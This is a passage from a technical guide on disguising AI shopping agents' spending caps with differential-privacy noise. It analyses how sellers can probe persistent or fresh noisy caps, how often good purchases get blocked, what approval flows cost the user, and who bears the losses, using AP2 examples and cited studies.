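These bounds compare what two users with different limits might pay, but they don't stop a seller from reading a user's cap and charging exactly that amount. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues point out that a differentially private medical study can't guarantee that participants' health insurance premiums will stay the same, only that taking part adds little to the risk of an increase.

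Suppose the software uses two-sided noise with a scale of $20, and the seller charges whatever cap it sees. A user with a $200 limit pays $200 on average, and a user with a $180 limit pays $180. The ratio of these averages is 1.11, within the 2.7 that epsilon 1 allows. The privacy guarantee holds and the seller remains unsure of each user's true limit, but neither user saves anything on average, and each pays more than their true limit half the time.

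One-sided noise can save the user money, but only because it lowers the cap. If the software hides $5 differences and the headphones cost the seller $120, a seller who charges the cap saves the user about $25 on average. A fixed cap of $175 would save the same amount. If the software hides $20 differences, the cap is above the seller's cost in only 20% of attempts. The user saves about $60 on each of those purchases, or $12 per attempt, while a fixed cap of $180 would save them $20 every time.

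The results differ a little if the seller knows the $200 limit and the method but must name a price before seeing the cap. When the noise hides $5 differences, the seller's best price is about $167. The seller makes the sale 90% of the time, and the user's surplus averages about $30 per attempt. When the noise hides $20 differences, the seller charges $140 and sells only 7% of the time, so the user's surplus averages about $4.

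Other sellers will allow for the noise and charge a different price, which can be higher or lower than the one they would have charged without it. In the model of Fallah and colleagues, too much noise makes the seller stop charging certain prices altogether, even to a group of customers who all value the product at exactly one of those prices, according to the seller's data.

### When the seller promises differential privacy

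A marketplace that calls its pricing differentially private might still use a user's cap to set their price. The user could reasonably take the term to rule this out, but in research on private pricing it usually means something else. *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Personalized Pricing with Demand Learning* (2020), for example, describes a retailer that learns from each sale and adjusts its prices. The retailer adds noise to stop an outsider who watches those changes from working out what an earlier customer bought.

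*Differential Privacy in Personalized Pricing with Nonparametric Demand Models* (Chen, Miao and Wang, 2021) describes two versions of this promise. In the central version, the platform keeps customers' real data but ensures that later prices reveal little about any one customer. In the local version, the platform stores only disguised records, which also protects past customers if somebody steals the data. Both versions let the platform use the current customer's real data to set that customer's price, so if the data includes a $200 cap, the platform can charge $200 without breaking the promise.

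Extending the protection to the current customer would defeat the purpose of personalised pricing. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the seller's lost revenue would then grow in proportion to its number of customers. With their own local version, the shortfall over T customers grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/5) for their central version, if the seller uses one piece of information about each customer and keeps epsilon fixed. They prove that no local method can do substantially better than T^(2/3). A seller therefore has a financial reason to prefer the central version, in which it keeps the real data.

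A reviewer checking a differential privacy claim should ask who adds the noise, who sees the cap beforehand, and which differences the guarantee covers, as well as the values of epsilon and delta. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives guidance on checking such claims.

Some private pricing systems would help a user who sets a spending cap. In *Differentially Private Online Item Pricing* (Huh, 2023), the seller draws its prices at random before each buyer arrives and keeps them hidden. The buyer names a set of items and a maximum bid. If the total price is within the bid, the buyer pays that price and gets the rest of the bid back. An agent that bid $200 for headphones with a hidden price of $140 would pay $140.

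The seller draws the price before the buyer bids, so the bid can't affect the current price, and differential privacy limits how much it can affect later ones. Huh proves that buyers then gain little from misstating their limits, even if they return, as long as they value future savings sufficiently less than present ones. The user could give the agent an exact cap of $200 and avoid the blocked purchases that a noisy cap would cause. But the system is designed for goods with unlimited supply, and it requires the seller to adopt it and users to have some way to check that the seller draws the price first.

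## Decide when the noise is drawn again

After setting the size of the noise, a designer must decide how long each draw lasts. The software can draw fresh noise for every attempt to buy, or make one persistent draw and reuse it. If the noise is fresh each time, repeated attempts soon get a purchase past the cap and can expose the true limit. A persistent draw keeps the true limit uncertain, but a seller can still find the effective cap and charge that amount.

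### How repeated attempts defeat fresh draws

Suppose the user's limit is $200, the software lowers it by a new random cut of up to $40 for each attempt, and a seller asks $190 for the headphones. Each attempt has a 25% chance of succeeding, because the cut must be $10 or less. If the agent keeps trying, the chance that the purchase goes through rises to 76% within five attempts and 94% within ten. This can happen even if the seller doesn't understand the scheme, because an agent that treats a failed payment as a glitch will try again anyway.

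A seller who can read the caps, such as a marketplace that runs the user's wallet, also learns the limit. A random cut never raises the cap, so the highest cap seen so far is the closest to the limit. On average, the highest of n caps is 40/(n + 1) dollars below the limit, which is $20 for one cap, about $3.60 for ten and 40 cents for 100. A seller who sees only acceptances and refusals can estimate the limit from how often the agent accepts a price. If a regular customer's agent accepts a price of $190 a quarter of the time, and the seller knows that cuts are spread evenly between $0 and $40, the limit must be about $10 above that price.

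The seller can cancel out most of the two-sided Laplace noise by averaging the caps. Averaging 100 draws with a scale of $20 leaves an error of about $3, and taking the median leaves about $2. If the user typed a round number, either estimate is usually close enough to identify it.

The composition rule in differential privacy describes this loss. The epsilons of separate noisy outputs add up, as Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues (2022) state in *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy*. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi and Gambs, 2023) explains that, in the worst case, the total grows in proportion to the number of outputs because an attacker can average the noise away.

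With a noise scale of $20, one noisy cap has an epsilon of 1 for limits $20 apart, so five caps with fresh noise have a total epsilon of up to 5. A seller who initially considers limits of $180 and $200 equally likely can be at most 73% sure after one cap, but up to 99% sure after five. The failure probability, delta, also adds up, so at 0.01 per cap it can reach 0.1 after ten caps.

Adding more noise to each draw is impractical. To keep the total epsilon at 1 over twelve caps, the software would need a noise scale twelve times larger. Even if the one-sided method hid only $5 differences, it would then lower the cap by about $240 on average, more than the $200 limit.

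### Reusing one draw

With a persistent draw, the software picks one noisy cap, say $177, and compares every later price with it. Anything computed from a differentially private result alone keeps the same guarantee, a property called post-processing, so a thousand probes use no more epsilon than one. With Laplace noise at a scale of $20, a seller that starts out thinking the user's limit is equally likely to be $180 or $200 can become at most 73% sure of either, however many prices it tries. If the noise is instead a random cut of up to $40, a seller that discovers the $177 cap knows only that the limit is between $177 and $217.

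This works only if the true limit affects the answers solely through the noisy cap. If the software accepts a $185 purchase because it is still within the user's true limit, the seller learns something new about that limit. The same happens if the software asks the user for an exception and the user agrees.

### How privacy systems came to reuse noise

Software companies met this problem when they collected telemetry, the data that programs send back about how people use them. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google used in its Chrome browser. It builds on a survey technique for sensitive yes-or-no questions, in which people flip coins in secret and give the true answer three-quarters of the time, so anyone can deny that a single answer was true. But if the same person answers 100 times with fresh coin flips and says "yes" 75 times, the chance that the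 truth is "no" is less than one in a billion trillion.

RAPPOR therefore randomises each true value once, then stores the noisy answer and reuses it (memoisation). But a long random answer that never changes can identify the browser that sends it, so RAPPOR also adds fresh noise to every report. With enough reports, a collector can work out the stored answer but not the true value behind it.

A persistent cap could identify a customer in the same way. There are about 4,000 whole-cent amounts between $160 and $200, so two shops that both see a cap of $177.43 can guess that they have the same customer, even if the card number has changed. Rounding the noisy cap down to a multiple of $5 leaves about eight possible amounts. Rounding lowers the cap by another $2.50 on average and doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

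Stored answers protect people less well when the true value keeps changing. If every new value gets its own noisy answer, the collector again receives many independent clues to roughly the same number. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of asking people for their age in days, where each report is closely related to the last. Microsoft faced a more ordinary case with daily app use in seconds, which is rarely the same two days running.

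In *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017), Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin solve this by rounding first. Each device picks a random offset that sets where its rounding steps fall, and stores one noisy answer for each step. Small changes in the value then usually produce the same answer. Over 31 days, more than 2 million of 3 million users stayed on a single step. Microsoft used the method on millions of Windows 10 devices.

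If a stored answer switches, the collector can still tell that the user's value has changed, but not what it was before or after. Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues measured this with a version of Microsoft's method that sorts values into ranges. The server detected every change for practically all users when devices reported on every range, but for fewer than one user in 10,000 when each device reported on only one. Storing a cap to the cent is closer to reporting on every range, which is another reason to round it.

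A low epsilon for each report can also be misleading. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that Apple's system used an epsilon of 1 or 2 for each piece of data but allowed a total of up to 16 per day across four uses. At epsilon 16, a result can be nearly 9 million times as likely under one true value as under another. A reviewer who sees "epsilon 1 per purchase" should ask for the total over the life of the account.

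Software can regenerate the same noise from a starting value, or seed, instead of storing every draw. Diffix, a system for answering statistical questions about private data, works this way. Part of its noise depends only on the condition in the question, so an attacker can't average it away by asking again (*Diffix-Birch*, 2018). Another part also depends on which people match the question. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could exploit this dependence to infer private facts about individuals.

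A designer of caps can avoid a similar mistake by generating the noise from a secret key and a label, such as "headphones, 2026". If the noise were generated from the true limit alone, a seller who knew the method could calculate the cap for every whole-dollar limit and see which one matched.

### What a reused draw leaves exposed

A persistent draw keeps the effective cap fixed while a seller probes for it. Once the seller finds that cap, it can raise its price to match without knowing the true limit. If the cap is somewhere between $0 and $256, a seller who halves the range with each probe can find it to within a dollar in eight probes. If the seller already knows that the cap is between $160 and $200, six are enough.

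An accepted price normally ends in a sale, so for this search the seller needs a way to test prices without selling. The agent might confirm that a price is acceptable before it commits, or the seller might cancel the checkout after the agent accepts. A seller with a regular customer can instead spread the search over several purchases.

Sellers on eBay have done something similar. eBay's proxy system bids for a buyer up to a hidden maximum that the buyer sets. Engelberg and Williams (2009), in *eBay's proxy bidding*, describe a "Discover-and-Stop" strategy in which a seller, or an accomplice, bids on the seller's own item and takes the high bidder's full surplus. They estimate that 1.39% of all eBay bids came from people using this strategy. In their model, eBay makes more profit when sellers do this, so a marketplace may have little reason to stop sellers from doing the same with agents'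 spending caps.

A seller with one item can start high and lower its price until the agent accepts. Against a persistent cut of up to $40, it sells at or just below the effective cap, much as if it had known the cap before quoting. In the earlier example, where one seller in five was strategic, this reduces the user's average gain from about $5.90 to $1.90 per item, less than the $2.50 from a fixed cut of $25.

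The table extends that example to sellers who get several chances. The strategic seller knows how many attempts it has and chooses the most profitable series of prices. Ordinary shops keep the same price, and the agent tries each one up to the same number of times.

| Attempts allowed per seller | Gain per item, fresh cut of up to $40 | Gain per item, persistent cut of up to $40 | Gain per item, fixed cut of $25 |
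|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.87 | $5.87 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $4.93 | $3.87 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $3.29 | $2.67 | $2.50 |
| 10 | $2.13 | $2.27 | $2.50 |
| No limit | $0 | $1.87 | $2.50 |

With five attempts against a persistent cut, the strategic seller does best by asking for $192, $184, $176, $168 and finally $160. Fresh draws do better than a persistent one when there are only a few attempts, because a purchase at an ordinary shop gets another chance after an unlucky cut blocks it. But the table covers a single purchase and leaves out what the seller learns for the next one. A seller who deals with the same customer every month keeps learning from fresh draws, and eventually the customer has no protection.

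### How long a draw should last

The software should draw the noise once, for the user's original instruction, and copy the same cap into each new mandate. If it drew again for each mandate, one instruction could lead to many draws, because mandates can be very short. The one in AP2's worked example lasts an hour, so an agent that renewed it all day would get 24 draws. A user who signed a new mandate after a failed purchase would also get a fresh draw.

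If the noise is drawn again every month, a seller who asks $190 gets twelve tries a year and has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the seller can read the caps, the highest of the twelve will on average be about $3 below the limit. Drawing less often reveals less, but a user who draws a $38 cut then keeps the resulting $162 cap for longer.

A separate draw for each seller avoids some of that bad luck, because an agent blocked at one shop may succeed at another. But if ten sellers pool their records, they have ten draws from the same limit, and the highest is typically within $4 of it. This can happen without any conspiracy if one marketplace hosts all ten shops or one payment company processes all their sales. Shops under the same operator should at least share a draw.

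Drawing the noise separately for each item is safe if the user has set unrelated limits, such as $200 for headphones and $80 for a kettle. It is risky if the user has one general limit of $200, because a seller could list the same headphones in three colours and get three draws. It is also risky if the limits follow a pattern, such as always allowing 20% more than the list price, because what a seller learns about one limit helps it guess the rest.

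The default that best protects the true limit is to draw the noise once for each limit the user sets, and to use that draw with all sellers until the user changes the limit. Sellers who pool their records can then learn no more than the noisy cap. However, an unlucky draw blocks the same purchases at every seller.

### When the limit or the budget changes

Suppose the software has subtracted a random $23 from a user's $200 limit, and the user then raises the limit to $220. If the software keeps the same cut, the cap rises from $177 to $197, and a seller who knows both caps learns that the user added exactly $20. If it draws a new cut, the size of the change is less clear, but the seller now has two independent clues to what the user will pay. Neither choice is clearly better, although keeping the cut reveals less if the user edits the limit often and the seller doesn't care about the size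 of each edit.

Rounding in the style of Ding and colleagues can hide small edits. The software could round the true limit down to steps $20 apart, starting from a secret offset, and store one noisy cap for each step. A $5 increase would then cross a step only one time in four. Rounding down lowers the cap by another $10 on average. Because the caps are stored, a user who changes the limit from $200 to $250 and back gets the old cap again. Otherwise, the user could get a new draw by saving the same limit again.

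A lower limit has to take effect immediately, even if the change reveals information to sellers. If the user reduces the limit to $170 while the effective cap is $177, the cap must fall to $170 or less. A shop that sold the user something for $175 last week may notice when the agent refuses the same price, but keeping the old cap would let the agent overspend.

Budgets for repeated purchases leak differently because each payment uses up part of a fixed total. Suppose a user has a $1,000 budget and has spent $870 of it at one shop. If the shop sees a $140 purchase fail and a $130 purchase succeed, it can add the $870 it has already received and work out that the budget is between $1,000 and $1,010. Adding noise to the cap on each payment does not prevent this.

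Adding fresh noise to the remaining balance at every purchase would give the shop another clue to the same budget each time. The software should instead draw one noisy budget, perhaps $940, and subtract all spending from that. It also needs to treat related numbers as one secret. If the user's budget is always five times their cap, a noisy budget and a noisy cap are both clues to the same number, so their epsilons add up.

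### Limiting the number of attempts

AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This stops the agent from approving several checkouts at once and using the same authority twice. It also makes a seller probe one price at a time, but the agent can try again after each rejection, with no limit on the number of attempts, so the eight-step search still works.

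A designer who wants a limit has to add one, and it is better enforced outside the language model. AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker, and a manipulated agent could ignore its own count. The credential provider is a better choice because it receives every payment request. Ordinary code that guards the agent's signing key could also keep count. However, neither receives the prices that an agent turns down in conversation. If the bargaining agent knows the effective cap, the software has to count those quotes as well.

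Persistent draws make it easier to tell probing from honest retries. Retrying the same price gives the same answer, so the software can allow it freely after a lost connection. The seller can learn more about the cap only by trying a price between the highest one accepted and the lowest one refused. With fresh draws, every retry is another chance to get a purchase through. The software could reuse the draw when the agent resubmits the same checkout, but the seller can get around that by issuing a new checkout at the same price.

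Even a well-designed limit on attempts will block some good purchases. Suppose the effective cap is $177 and the software allows two prices per shop. The shop asks for $190, then $180 with a coupon, and the agent refuses both. A week later the headphones go on sale for $170, which the cap allows, but the agent has no attempts left. In the mixed-seller example, a persistent cut does better than the fixed $25 cut with up to six attempts, so the limit doesn't have to be as low as two. Restoring attempts after a few weeks would also help, although a patient seller could use them to continue its search.

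AP2's rule for recurring purchases could make legitimate retries harder. It measures the required interval from the last time the agent presented the mandate, not from the last successful payment. If the rule is read literally, a failed attempt under a monthly mandate could use up the one attempt allowed that month. Developers should decide whether failed attempts count before they add their own limit.

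Technical faults can use up attempts too. insumermodel's *Show Me Your Settlement State Machine* describes a reported bug in an AP2 code sample that marks a payment token as used before the payment has gone through. If the payment then fails, the merchant rejects an honest retry even though no money has moved. An attempt counter could fail in the same way. It should record an attempt only after the software has compared a new price with the cap, so that a timeout or a declined card doesn't count.

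## Plan for the purchases that noise blocks

Suppose a shop sells the headphones to everyone for $185. The user's true limit is $200, but the software has drawn an effective cap of $177, so the agent refuses. With a plain $200 cap, the agent would have bought them and left the user $15 better off. The outcome for the user now depends on what the agent does next.

| What the agent does | Example | User's surplus |
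|---|---|---|
| Buys elsewhere | The same headphones for $170 | $30 |
| Buys something worse | A pair worth $160 to the user, for $155 | $5 |
| Waits | The same headphones for $175, two weeks later | $25, minus the cost of the wait |
| Asks the user | The user approves $185 | $15, minus the cost of the interruption |
| Gives up | No headphones | $0 |

Shoppers react to an empty shelf in much the same ways. *Stock out management* lists switching to another pack, brand or store, postponing the purchase, and cancelling it. In a survey by the grocery research group IGD, reported in Daily Research News Online's *When Stocks Run Out... Do Customers Run Off?* (2003), 37% of shoppers said they would go to another store and 6% said they would not buy at all. Switching stores is less helpful to an agent whose noisy cap applies everywhere, because the other store must also charge a lower price.

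The user is least likely to notice a worse product. Hoang and Breugelmans (2022), in *Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock*, point out that online grocery customers can pick their own substitute while they are still ordering, but if an item runs out later, the retailer has to choose for them. A shopping agent likewise has to choose for a user who is away. AP2 offers a partial safeguard by letting the user sign a list of acceptable items, such as the red and blue versions of a shoe. The agent can then switch between those items but can't substitute a cheaper model that the user never considered.

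Waiting does almost no harm when the agent is buying something like dishwasher tablets. If the user has three weeks' supply left, the agent can refuse today's price and check again next week, perhaps during a promotion. Waiting is riskier for concert tickets because they can sell out. In AP2's example, a user wants two tickets for no more than $1,000. If they cost $900 and the software cuts the cap by a random 0–20%, the effective cap is too low half the time. If the tickets sell out before the agent can buy them, the user loses $100 of surplus and has no second chance, except perhaps at a resale price above $1,000. An air fare can also rise past the user's true limit after the agent refuses it.

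An agent can't tell from a price limit which of these situations it is in. *Emotional Reactions to Stockouts* reviews research that found urgency and brand loyalty affect how shoppers respond when an item is unavailable. The software therefore needs to ask for a deadline and acceptable alternatives when the user gives the instruction.

### Evidence from refused card payments

The closest evidence on wrongly blocked purchases comes from false declines, in which a bank or merchant refuses a legitimate card payment. Good figures are scarce. *Declined card transactions*, by the payments consultants Hay and Saywell, puts the decline rate for online card payments in the European Economic Area and the UK at 10% for domestic purchases and 18% for cross-border ones. But those rates include payments that banks were right to refuse. Hay and Saywell classify about a quarter of all declines as ones that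 merchants could act on. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* estimates that about one consumer in 15 had a legitimate payment declined for suspected fraud in 2017, but this estimate doesn't account for how many payments each person made.

In *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2020) tested when card payments are refused by paying on two websites while varying the amount, the region and the data about the buyer's device. In the card's home region, fewer than 5% of ordinary payments failed, but 40% failed when the researchers changed one factor. Abroad, about 60% failed with nothing else changed, and any further change made refusal almost certain. An agent that pays from an unfamiliar server might look just as unusual to a bank, and its user would then face the bank's refusals as well as those caused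 by noise.

Banks accept some false declines because fraud is rare and hard to pick out. Fraud made up 0.0337% of card transactions in 2023, according to the *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of France's Observatory for the Security of Payment Means. At that rate, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate payments would raise about 30 false alarms for every fraud.

Noisy caps have the same problem when strategic sellers are rare. If ordinary shops' prices are spread evenly from $100 to $200, a random cut of up to $40 blocks a fifth of purchases from them. For each strategic seller the agent meets, the noise therefore blocks less than one ordinary purchase if one seller in five is strategic, but about 20 if one in 100 is.

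There is less evidence on what customers do after a false decline. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) describes customers who abandon the purchase, try again or use another card. Its cost estimate assumes that half of the blocked sales no longer happen on the original card. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers who experience more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. Visa sells fraud-detection tools, and the declines may not explain all of that difference, because people whose cards often fail may differ in other ways. Still, if noise blocked a fifth of an agent's attempts, the agent would reach its fourth refusal after about 20 attempts.

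A declined card, like an agent's refusal, stops a purchase the customer wanted because of a rule they can't see, but it is usually easier to get around. The shopper in Visa's example pays another way. When card systems fail in Dutch shops, three-quarters of merchants ask for cash during the first half-hour, according to Betaalvereniging Nederland's *Six out of ten retail business owners say they are prepared*. Another card doesn't help when an agent has decided the price is too high, and the user may be away and find out only after the tickets have gone. False-decline figures therefore probably understate the share of blocked purchases that an agent's user would lose for good.

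### Return to the user for approval

The obvious remedy is to ask the user whenever the price falls between the effective cap and the true limit. In AP2, a merchant or credential provider that can't confirm that a purchase meets the signed conditions can return an `unresolved_constraint` error. The agent then takes the merchant's signed checkout to a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model. The user sees the headphones and the $185 price, confirms with a fingerprint or similar check, and signs closed mandates for that one purchase. The credential provider checks the user's signature directly, so the cap in the open mandate no longer applies.

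However, a price above the cap may never reach this path. AP2 has another error, `invalid_mandate`, for a mandate that fails to authorise the requested action, and it treats that error as final. If the software has written $177 into the mandate as the maximum, a credential provider that receives a $185 payment can see that it is too high, so `invalid_mandate` is the more natural reply. Inventing a special "noisy cap" condition could send even a $120 purchase to the user, because companies must treat any condition they don't recognise as failed.

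It is safer for the software around the agent to compare the price with the effective cap before it presents any mandate, and to start the direct approval itself, so that the merchant sees no failed payment.

Direct approval also leaves the original cap unchanged. By contrast, according to the payment company Reap's *Agentic Payment FAQ*, a total above the cap fails and the user has to approve a new mandate. This works because Reap's caps are exact. With noise, a user might sign a new mandate for $190, get an effective cap of $172 and see the same $185 purchase fail again.

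The user also has to answer in time. Card issuers occasionally demand an extra security check, and Reap gives the user five minutes to approve it. Someone who is asleep or on a plane would miss a similar deadline for approving a headphone purchase.

How often the agent has to ask depends on how many prices fall just below the limit. The table assumes a $200 limit, ordinary shops, and prices spread evenly across each range.

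| Range of prices | Random cut of up to $20 | Random cut of up to $40 | Fixed cut of $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100–$150 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $100–$200 | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| $150–$200 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| $170–$190 | 12.5% | 50% | 75% |

With a random cut of up to $40 and prices from $100 to $200, a user who makes two such purchases a week would get about 21 approval requests a year. Each approval would recover an average of $13.33 in surplus, a third of the largest possible cut, which may be enough to justify a tap on a phone. For a $20 lunch with a random cut of up to $4, the same calculation gives $1.33, and many people would rather the agent bought the lunch without asking.

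### How approvals teach sellers to wait

The figures so far assume that sellers don't respond to the approvals. The strategic seller from the earlier examples, whose cost is $120, charges $160 when the agent's cap is randomly cut by up to $40, because a higher price might lose the sale. If the user approves every price up to $200, that risk disappears, and the seller can ask for $200 and wait for the user to approve it after the agent refuses.

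If one seller in five is strategic, the user would then receive a request on 36% of attempts, made up of every attempt with a strategic seller and a fifth of attempts at ordinary shops. After answering them all, the user would pay exactly as much as under a plain $200 cap.

Occasional approvals also raise the price. Suppose the user approves a share q of requests, whatever the price, and the seller knows this. At a price p between $160 and $200, the seller's expected profit is:

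(p − 120) × [(200 − p) + q(p − 160)] / 40

The first term in the square brackets covers the draws in which the cap allows the purchase, and the second covers refusals that the user overturns. The seller's best price is 160 + 20q/(1 − q) dollars, up to a maximum of $200. The seller charges about $167 if the user approves a quarter of requests, $180 if the user approves half, and $200 if the user approves two-thirds or more. Real users would probably approve $165 more readily than $195, which would hold the price down somewhat.

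A seller can learn this without knowing about the noise, just by seeing that customers often pay for a checkout ten minutes after the agent turned it down. AP2 also lets a merchant bring the user back if the merchant isn't sure it can fulfil the order as instructed. A seller could misuse that option to bypass an agent that bargains well and present its price to a user who just wants to be finished.

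Approvals are much less risky when the seller charges everyone the same. If an anonymous visitor also sees $185, the seller did not raise its price for this user, and the user's approval doesn't reward it for holding out. If the price applies only to this user, the refusal should stand.

### Rules that avoid the refusal

Checking for a personal price makes several of these requests unnecessary. The next table uses the earlier example, where one seller in five is strategic and the other shops' prices range from $100 to $200. The gains do not account for the burden of interruptions.

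| Rule | Gain per attempt over a plain $200 cap | Purchases lost | Requests to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cut of up to $40, refusals final | $5.87 | 16% | None |
| Same cut, user approves every request | $0 | None | 36% |
| Same cut, user approves only prices offered to everyone | $8.00 | None | 16% |
| Same cut, applied only to sellers that adjust prices | $8.00 | None | None |

Once the software has confirmed that a price is the same for everyone, asking the user to approve the purchase only interrupts them. The software can apply the user's true limit to that purchase and keep a lower cap, fixed or random, for prices that are negotiable or personal. It will misclassify some sellers, though. If a strategic seller can count on being exempted from the lower cap by mistake some of the time, the price rises just as it does with occasional approvals.

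Comparing prices before refusing a purchase is easier than classifying sellers. If the agent's cap is $177 and a shop charges $185, the agent can first check what others charge. If another shop charges $165, the agent should buy there, as it should even without noise. If every shop charges about $185, the software can treat that as the market price and let the purchase through under the true limit.

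Even without such an exception, comparing shops prevents many blocked purchases. If shops set their prices independently between $100 and $200, the random cut blocks 20% of purchases when the agent checks one shop, about 5% when it checks two and under 2% when it checks three. The average lowest price also falls from $150 at one shop to $125 across three, with or without noise in the cap. Real shops watch one another's prices, so the improvement would be smaller. There is no improvement when an item has only one seller, which may be true even if it has several listings, because they may belong to the same company.

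An exemption for essential or time-limited purchases covers some of the purchases that noise would block. It suits groceries, medicine and face-value concert tickets, because the user has a lot to lose from a refusal and the seller usually posts its price. Resale tickets are harder, because the seller may negotiate and the buyer has little time. A fixed lower cap the user has chosen is probably better for them than a random one, since the user at least knows in advance which prices the agent will refuse.

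The user's instruction should determine whether an exemption applies. If the software relied on a shop's claim of urgency, any shop could switch off the noise by announcing that only two pairs were left. Relaxing the cap as a deadline approaches is also risky. AP2 lets users sign a date range for a payment, and a seller who can read the last date could refuse to lower its price until then. An exemption that applies from the start gives the seller no reason to wait.

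### Who bears the loss

Noise blocks purchases only when the price is close to the limit, so it mostly affects people with little room in their budgets. Suppose two people want the $185 headphones. One has only $200 to spend. The other sets a limit of $300 but expects to pay much less. A random cut of up to $40 in the cap blocks the first person's purchase 62.5% of the time. It never blocks the second person's, because that cap can't fall below $260. Against a strategic seller with a cost of $120, the cut saves each of them $40, but only the first person risks losing the purchase at an ordinary shop.

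The second person could also avoid any remaining blocks by entering a higher limit, but someone with $200 in the bank who enters $240 risks an overdraft or another declined payment. Making the random cut a percentage of the limit doesn't remove the difference, because with a cut of up to 20%, the second person's cap would still never fall below $240.

People who are short of money already have more payments refused. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *52% of Payment Declines Are Debit Cards*, consumers living paycheck to paycheck had 8.1% of their retail payments declined if they struggled with bills, compared with 2.1% if they paid their bills comfortably. PYMNTS's *How People Pay Report* found that 7.1% of struggling consumers' grocery payments failed, 12 times the share among financially stable consumers. Many of these declines presumably happened because the money wasn't there. Noise would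 also block purchases that the same people could afford.

Blocked purchases also hurt shops that did not use the cap to set their prices. If the headphones cost the shop $120, it loses $65 in profit when a $185 sale is blocked, more than four times the $15 surplus that the user loses.

A designer can let users mark a limit as a hard budget and turn noise off by default for those limits. The agent can still bargain towards a lower target price, which protects some of the surplus without blocking a good offer. A provider that tests noise should report blocked purchases separately for users who buy near their limits. An average of 10% of purchases blocked could mean that half the users never lose a purchase and the other half lose one in five.

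## Keep the user informed and in charge

A blocked purchase is easier to accept if the user knew it might happen, can see why it did, and can stop it happening again. For a disguised cap, control comes down to four tests:

1. The user can predict whether the agent will buy at a given price.
2. The agent never pays more than the user authorised.
3. The user can find out why a purchase failed.
4. The user can switch the scheme off.

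A team can run all four before launch. For the first, it can show people the setup screen and ask whether the agent would buy the headphones at $150, $170, $190 and $210. With a $200 limit and a random cut of up to $40, the right answers are yes, maybe, maybe and no. For the second, testers can try to make the agent pay $200.01, for example by adding delivery charges after it has agreed to a price. For the third, they can make purchases fail because of a random cut, a declined card and an expired mandate, then see whether users can tell the failures apart. For the fourth, they can switch the noise off and offer the headphones at $185, which should now go through, and at $201, which should still fail.

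The first two results depend largely on the type of noise. The table assumes a $200 limit, an agent that buys anything within its effective cap, and a user who knows how the scheme works.

| Scheme | Prices at which the user can't predict the outcome | Can the agent pay more than $200? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $175 | None | No |
| Random cut of up to $40, user sees the range | $160 to $200 | No |
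| Random cut of up to $40, drawn once, user sees the result | None | No |
| One-sided calibrated noise, hiding $5 differences | About $155 to $200 | No |
| One-sided calibrated noise, hiding $20 differences | About $22 to $200 | No |
| Two-sided calibrated noise with a scale of $20 | Any price | Yes, after half of all draws |

The one-sided rows use the version of the noise without tails. With tails, the cap has no lowest possible value, so the software couldn't give the user a range.

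A random cut to the spending cap that stays the same between attempts can be as predictable for the user as a fixed cap, because the software can show the user the reduced cap. The scheme only needs to hide the true limit from sellers, since the user already knows it. If the software draws a new cut for each attempt, any reduced cap it shows would be out of date by the next attempt, so the user can only see the range.

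Showing the result does tempt users to draw again. If the software allowed it, someone who disliked a cap of $177 could keep drawing until the cap was at least $190, which would take four draws on average. Once enough users did this, the strategic seller from the earlier examples would charge $190 instead of $160, and the user would keep $10 instead of $40. The software should show the draw but not offer another one.

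Switching the noise off is a better option for a user who doesn't want the risk. This should restore the $200 cap, not remove it, and should require the user's own confirmation so that a manipulated agent can't do it. The software also has to cancel any mandate it has already issued. Otherwise, a user who replaces a $177 mandate with a $200 one has two active mandates, and the agent could buy two pairs of headphones. AP2 recommends that agents give users a way to manage active mandates and notify them even about autonomous purchases, but it leaves the design to developers.

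### What users want from a limit

Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults surveyed in the US, the UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent paying autonomously, even if they could set limits and rules in advance. They wanted to approve purchases and to know what the agent had done and why. They also expected the AI platform to take responsibility for mistakes, so a provider whose software blocks purchases without telling the user should expect to get the complaints.

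The share of people willing to delegate depends heavily on the question. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers and found that at most 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even for things like household supplies. But 42% of American millennials in a survey reported by Retail Dive would let an agent buy within a $250 budget if they could return the item within seven days. Only about a third would do so without the right to return it. In a survey covered by Chain Store Age, 53% would require approval before any purchase, and 39% would need to be able to review or cancel purchases without penalty.

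These are answers to hypothetical questions, and companies that sell marketing or logistics services ran the last two surveys. The answers still give a designer a reason to consider a return policy before adding noise to the spending cap, because returns let the user undo a bad purchase without the risk that a randomly lowered cap will block a good one.

People also disagree about when an agent should act alone. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play the part of a shopper and decide whether an agent should buy, ask first or not buy. They collected 1,110 judgments on 270 cases involving clothes and hotels. The cases varied in price, return policy, time pressure and how well the product information answered the shopper's concerns. "Ask first" was the most common answer. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted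 the rest with a median score of 0.79, better than any of the language models and instructions the researchers tried.

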